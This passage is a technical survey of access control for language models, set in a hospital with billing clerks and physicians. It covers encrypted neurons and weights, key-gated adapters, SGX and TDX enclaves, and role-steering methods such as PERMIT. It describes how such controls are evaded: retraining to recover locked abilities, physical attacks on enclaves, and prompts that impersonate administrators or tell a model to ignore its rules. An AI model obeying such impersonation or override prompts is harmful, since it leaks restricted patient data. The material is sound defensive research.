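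Withdrawing a permission is therefore much harder than granting one. The researchers suggest that a household device could switch to a child mode by changing its keys. That works if the manufacturer controls the device's memory, but a billing company that has already decrypted the neurons its role permits can keep them after its contract ends.

Users can also retrain the missing parts. A company with most of a model could fill the gaps with new neurons and train them on public medical questions. The reported tests of *SECNEURON* do not include this attack, but experiments on related methods suggest that its success depends on which parts the owner has locked. In *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), researchers removed the most important components from an image generator's weights, then trained the damaged model on up to 100,000 samples. A score for how well its pictures matched their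 captions rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model, so the attack recovered most of the lost performance.

Memorised facts are harder than skills to recover by retraining. El Feghali and colleagues, who lock abilities by rearranging weights, let an attacker retrain the published model on half of the 400 invented biographies. After 100 passes through the data, the model could not recall any facts from the other half. This makes sense because public data can reteach a skill but contains nothing about an invented person. The key was also useless to someone who knew up to 90% of it.

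The number of separable tasks is limited too. The paper proves that the smallest sets of neurons whose removal disables each task cannot together contain more neurons than the model has. The researchers found usable sets of about 15% of the neurons per task, which leaves room for at most six tasks. Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee that the tasks can be separated. The researchers advise against fine divisions, such as treating Python code and Java code as separate tasks.

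This is a serious problem for the hospital because choosing procedure codes and answering clinical questions both require medical vocabulary, so the clerk would get many of the same neurons as the physician. Locking the remaining neurons would not protect the psychiatrist's note either, because any useful assistant can copy a passage from its prompt. The hospital would do better to apply the same attribute-based encryption to the note itself.

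### Policies attached to files and adapters

*CryptoTensors* addresses the simpler question of who may load a model at all. It extends Safetensors, a common file format for weights. Each weight matrix is encrypted with its own 256-bit AES key, and a master key encrypts those keys. The file's header stays readable so that existing software can still find each matrix, and a digital signature protects the header from tampering. The header also contains two policies. The loading software checks one on the user's machine, and a remote key server checks the other before releasing the master key.

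Only the remote check can stop a dishonest user, who could edit the loading software to skip the local check. After the checks, the software keeps the decrypted weights in ordinary memory. Because one master key decrypts everything, a billing clerk and a physician who both pass the policy get the same model.

Encryption adds only about a quarter of a kilobyte per matrix. In tests with Hugging Face's Transformers library, a model with eight billion weights generated text at the usual speed but took 25.6 seconds to load instead of 4.6, mostly because the prototype copies data several times. Decrypting a 300 MiB matrix took only about 0.055 seconds. An owner could also encrypt only the matrices that contain the results of private training.

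Other designs put the private part in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. This suits roles better than selecting neurons afterwards, since the owner decides what goes into each adapter. The hospital could publish the base model and encrypt a coding adapter under one policy and a clinical adapter under another. Ahn and colleagues also protect the base model by moving some of its components into the adapters. Their protected GPT-2 matched the original's output with an adapter, but only repeated the same word and punctuation mark without one. The extra computation on a smartphone was under 1%.

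But every adapter in that design restores the same base model, so any permitted role gets the base model's general abilities. The design relies on secure hardware to keep the restoration keys from the user, and its claimed security is practical resistance to attack, not cryptographic security. Several users who extracted their restored weights could also compare them, and an existing attack, Spectral DeTuning, recovers a base model from this kind of collection.

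*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a secret token at the start of the prompt to select an adapter. A valid token selects an adapter that reveals personal details from the training data, and anything else selects one that masks them. The selector chose correctly every time in tests on five models with one to eight billion weights. The selector is trained and uses no encryption, so the protection depends on the model staying on the owner's server. A clerk with the files could load the revealing adapter directly. While the model is on the server, the owner can replace a stolen token without retraining the adapters.

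Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, keep the decrypted adapter weights away from the user, who receives only answers. The adapter stays encrypted in storage, and its owner sends the key only to a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. Across 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as ordinary inference on the same machine and took about 1% longer.

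## How do trusted hardware and ordinary access checks compare?

The hardware that hides adapter weights from users can also imitate functional encryption. A program inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, holds a decryption key that the machine's operator cannot read. It decrypts a record, computes one authorised function and releases only the result. The user learns what a functional key would have revealed, but the machine needs only ordinary encryption.

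### A signature as a functional key

Fisch, Vinayagamurthy and colleagues, in *Iron*, built such a system in 2017 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel enclave technology. For the hospital and its billing company, it would work like this:

1. **Setup.** An enclave at the hospital generates two ordinary key pairs, one for encryption and one for signatures. The hospital publishes the public halves.
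2. **Decryption enclave.** The billing company starts a standard program in an enclave on its own server. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, and the hospital checks the signature and sends the secret decryption key to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
3. **Functional key.** The hospital writes F_clerk as a program and signs its fingerprint. The clerk receives this signature, which is the functional key.
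4. **Encryption.** Anyone encrypts records with the hospital's public key.
5. **Decryption.** The clerk starts the F_clerk program in a second enclave and gives it the signature and a ciphertext. The decryption enclave compares the signed fingerprint with the program that is actually running. If they match, it passes on the decryption key, and the F_clerk program decrypts the record and returns only its output.

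If the clerk edits the program to skip the role policy, the program's fingerprint no longer matches the signature. Pooling keys doesn't help either, because signatures on two programs cannot be combined into a signature on a third.

Using a hardware enclave, Fisch and colleagues made a functional key in 11 milliseconds. They also timed decryption for a function that reveals only the order of two encrypted numbers. It took 24 milliseconds on 172 bytes of ciphertext, while a software-only scheme took four minutes on 4.7 gigabytes. Starting the enclave took most of the 24 milliseconds, so the average over a thousand decryptions fell to 0.32 milliseconds.

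Early SGX programs could use only about 90 megabytes of protected memory, too little for a language model. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to graphics processors.

### What the chip maker has to get right

Fisch and colleagues prove that their system meets a simulation definition that no ordinary scheme can always meet. Their simulator also simulates the chip, so it can produce a fake ciphertext, wait until it receives f(x), and then have the simulated enclave output that value. *Steel*, a later protocol, extends this kind of proof to functions that use randomness or keep state between calls. A researcher's key could then add fresh noise to each total, or stop working after 100 answers.

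Both proofs assume that the chip behaves perfectly. Fisch and colleagues also tried the weaker assumption that an attacker learns nothing useful by watching the real chip, but under it they could not achieve functional encryption in its usual non-interactive form.

The hospital has to trust Intel as well as itself. Intel must keep the secret keys built into each chip from leaking from the factory, secure the servers that issue signing keys, and design the chip soundly. A failure would also expose more than losing a clerk's functional key would in a cryptographic scheme, because the billing company's enclave contains the decryption key for every record. Anyone who extracted a genuine chip's signing key could make ordinary software look like an enclave, and the hospital would send it the decryption key. A bug in the F_clerk program could also leak the key, because the program receives it.

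Enclaves can also leak secrets. By 2017, researchers had shown that other software on the same machine could infer them from an enclave's timing and memory use. Fisch and colleagues avoided these leaks by writing programs whose memory accesses and branches don't depend on secret data. This was easy for a program that compares two numbers but would be much harder for the software that runs a language model.

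At the time, nobody had demonstrated a physical attack on SGX. In 2025, several academic teams did so by attaching inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory, and some recovered signing keys. Chip makers replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks, and that operators should keep the machines physically secure. That is a reasonable answer if the enclave runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, which the clerk cannot enter, but it does not help if the machine sits in the billing company's office and the hospital distrusts the company.

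### Trusted Model Environments

An enclave hides a computation from the machine's operator but doesn't limit what the answer reveals. Duddu and He therefore add their own safeguards to a language model that runs in an enclave, and call the result a Trusted Model Environment. They tested it on three tasks: answering several people's questions about a document that somebody else owns, finding which categories several parties' private collections share, and searching a private database.

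The design has two layers of protection against leaks. During training, a simulated attacker shifts the model's hidden states towards revealing protected details, and the model learns to withhold them anyway. During use, a second model checks every answer for protected details, including paraphrased ones, and rewrites the answer to remove any it finds.

Duddu and He tested three models with seven to nine billion weights each. They used prompts built to extract the details, as well as indirect questions that asked the model to describe the details or spell them out. The table gives the range across the three models for the share of answers that leaked something, including by paraphrase.

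| Task | Hostile prompts, model alone | Hostile prompts, protected | Indirect questions, model alone | Indirect questions, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 49–66% | 2–5% |
| Shared categories | 49–100% | 2–4% | 15–64% | 3–4% |
| Database search | 80–100% | 0–3% | 67–100% | 1–5% |

Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. The true leakage is probably higher than the table shows, because a program chose the protected details and the test ignored any the program missed. The program looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a clerk could extract a diagnosis.

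A model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, while the check added 8.6 seconds and a rewrite added another 29.4. Producing signed evidence of the model, inputs and output added less than 0.2%, plus about a minute at startup to fingerprint the weights.

The enclave must also hide which records it reads. If a search opens only the most relevant patient files, the machine's operator can see which ones. Someone who saw only the accessed records could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. Duddu and He cut this to 5% by having the model read every record in a fixed order. But the extra time this took grew from 233% for 10 records to 2,567% for 80, and they consider the method impractical beyond 100,000. Response time can also reveal the length of an answer, so the model always generates a fixed number of tokens and software removes the padding.

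The hospital would be safer running M(q, D_clerk) in the enclave, which excludes the psychiatrist's note from the model's input, than relying on a second model to detect a leak.

### What confidential GPUs cost

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two models running on the same type of cloud machine with and without protection. At a fixed rate of requests, protection increased the time to first token by 22% for a model with seven billion weights and 28% for one with 30 billion. Total output fell by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the lower, protected figure.) The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. The paper suggests reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

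A newer benchmark suggests that much of this overhead may be avoidable. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured an overhead of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when serving a model with 229 billion weights. On a smaller model, one GPU lost 35–39% of its throughput with standard software settings, but less than 1% with full optimisation. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but they explain what causes the slowdown.

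The GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Each instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. The test program sent 181 instructions for every step of text generation, which made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling each step into one instruction cut the slowdown to 4%.

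These figures measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their machines with Secure Boot, which checks startup software, turned off. Still, a 40% slowdown is far smaller than the slowdown of about 100,000 times for homomorphic inference.

### Checks around a hosted model

If the model stays on the hospital's own server, ordinary software can enforce the roles. The login identifies the user, and the server looks up their role in the staff directory. The role must never come from the prompt, because a clerk could type "I am a physician".

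The server can then send each role to its own endpoint, a separate network address with its own instructions and data connections. The clerk's endpoint might connect to the claims database and procedure codes but not to the clinical notes. When the assistant searches for documents, a program removes any the role may not read and passes the rest to the model. An output filter can also check the answer, though it will make the same kinds of mistakes as the classifiers and models in the role-policy tests.

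Ordinary access checks protect the records from users but not from the server's administrators, who can read the records, change the role directory or switch off the filter. A physician can also lend the clerk a password, just as they could lend a functional key, but the hospital can cancel the password.

Some restrictions concern knowledge in the model itself, which a document filter cannot block. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to evade immunity may ask the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges only the text has to treat both people alike. An attacker can also split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones.

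Wybitul proposes verifying users instead, for example through an organisational email address and confirmation from their institution. Classifiers would sort the model's output into risk categories, each requiring certain credentials. An unverified user who asked about advanced virology would be refused and told which credential was missing. In borderline cases the model would continue, with extra logging and a later review. A separate filter may be less capable than the model it checks, so Wybitul also suggests training a small module inside the model to hold the virology knowledge. The system would check the user's credentials whenever that module activated. The paper reports no experiments, so its title overstates what it shows.

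Anthropic already offers two levels of access to the same underlying model, according to its announcement of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Users reach both over a network, so Anthropic can change the safeguards or withdraw access without recovering anything from users. However, vetting an organisation does not settle which of its employees should have access, so a hospital with Mythos would still need its own role checks.

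### Models that respect roles

Researchers have also tried to build the roles into the model. *Permissioned LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Jayaraman and colleagues, fine-tunes separate adapters on the data for each permission domain. A hospital could train a billing adapter only on claims, so it learned nothing from clinical notes. But each new role or changed permission may require more training, and an adapter trained on claims can still repeat a psychiatric note included in its prompt.

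In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the second problem by changing the hidden states as the model writes its answer. They gave a model the same question and document under different permissions and found that the hidden states differed mainly along a few directions. In a model with 3,584-dimensional hidden states, 56 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Their method learns a small set of such directions, then trains an adjustment for each role within them.

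Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the method has learned the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state's position along that direction is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2. If the clerk's adjustment sets a target position of 0 and the strength setting is 0.5, the software moves the hidden state halfway to that target, to (1.4, 0.2), and the model continues from this new state.

The test used a public collection of hospital records, with four roles, including medical staff and accountants, and four permission levels for each role. Every prompt contained the whole record, but the model had to answer using only the permitted fields.

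| Model and method | Answers that leaked restricted details | Accuracy on permitted details (F1) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no rules | 97.0% | 0.77 | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rules in the prompt | 42.2% | 0.54 | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PERMIT | 2.5% | 0.80 | 2.43 |

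When users pretended to be administrators or told the Llama model to ignore its rules, leakage rose to 14.0% with rules in the prompt but only to 1.0% with PERMIT. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls, which seems right. An attacker who studied the method might well extract more than these fixed prompts did.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no training. The software averages the hidden states of sample questions for each of five company departments. It then pushes each new hidden state towards the average for the user's own department and away from the others, and refuses the question if the distance is too great. Users who impersonated another role succeeded 28–31% of the time with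 rules in the prompt and 8–10% of the time with this method, which made answers take 10–25% longer. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, limit what the model can compute for a given request. They replace a weight matrix with a sum of matrices, each the product of one column and one row. A privilege level g sets how many of these the model may use. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 5) and (1, 2) is the sum of a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). For the input (2, 1), the full matrix gives (11, 4), but at g = 1 the model gets only (11, 0). Further training keeps the model usable at every level.

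A monitor collects signals such as the user's role or the apparent risk, an allocator chooses g, and an enforcer applies it to the weights. On a bracket-matching task, a model with about a billion weights still solved easy cases at moderate levels of g but lost accuracy on hard ones as g fell. In a model with half a billion weights, lowering g in selected layers could reduce performance on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology, while other subjects held up.

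This suits the hospital's roles better than nested levels would. Like locking neurons, though, it cannot protect a psychiatric note already in the prompt. Rauba and colleagues also warn that clever prompts or further training might recover a suppressed ability.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* scrambles the model's last hidden state by shuffling its entries, flipping signs and applying reflections. The right key reverses this. With Llama 3.2 3B, a role's key unlocked that role's answers for 93–96% of prompts, while another role's key worked for 3–8%. Output speed fell from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second. The quality tests used only about 20 examples each, so small differences in their scores are unreliable.

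In production, the software returns the block marker to a user without a key and never runs the model. An ordinary access check therefore stops the user, and the scrambling matters only if that check fails. The paper also assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling step, but a billing company with its own copy of the files could delete it. PERMIT and the other methods that leave the weights readable have the same weakness, while *SECNEURON* at least encrypts the neurons a role may not use.

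### Trust, proof and control

The table compares these options with functional encryption for arbitrary functions, where each role holds its own key.

| Approach | Whom the hospital trusts besides itself | Security proof | Slowdown | Revocation | Log of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional encryption | Nobody, if the mathematical assumptions hold | Yes, under those assumptions | About 10¹⁸ times, by a rough estimate | Not for issued keys; dates can limit new data | None |
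| Enclave with signed functions | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Yes, if the chip behaves perfectly | 1–40% on current GPUs | By expiry date or online check | Only if the enclave reports to the hospital |
| Trusted Model Environment | The same, plus the model that checks answers | None for what answers reveal | 4–21 times, mostly for checking answers | As for an enclave | Signed evidence of each run, if someone keeps it |
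| Checks on the hospital's server | Its administrators | None, but document rules can be exact | Very little | Immediate | Complete |
| Restrictions in the model, on that server | Its administrators and the model's training | None | From under 1% to about 40% | Immediate | Complete |

An enclave can check an expiry date before it decrypts anything, so a clerk's key could stop working in June even for old records. The enclave needs a reliable clock, because the billing company controls the rest of the machine. Limiting the number of answers is harder, because the enclave has to save its count on the company's disk, and the company could restore an older copy to regain answers it had already used. Fisch and colleagues say that SGX does not prevent this by default, and that several machines would also have to share one count.

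The hospital could instead program the enclave to request permission from the hospital's server before each query. The hospital could then cut off a clerk at once, set a budget and keep a log, much as with query tokens, and the enclave would still run the model at close to normal speed. The request could contain only the clerk's identity and role, so the hospital would not need to see the question. But if the hospital's server or network connection failed, the clerks could not use the assistant until service was restored.
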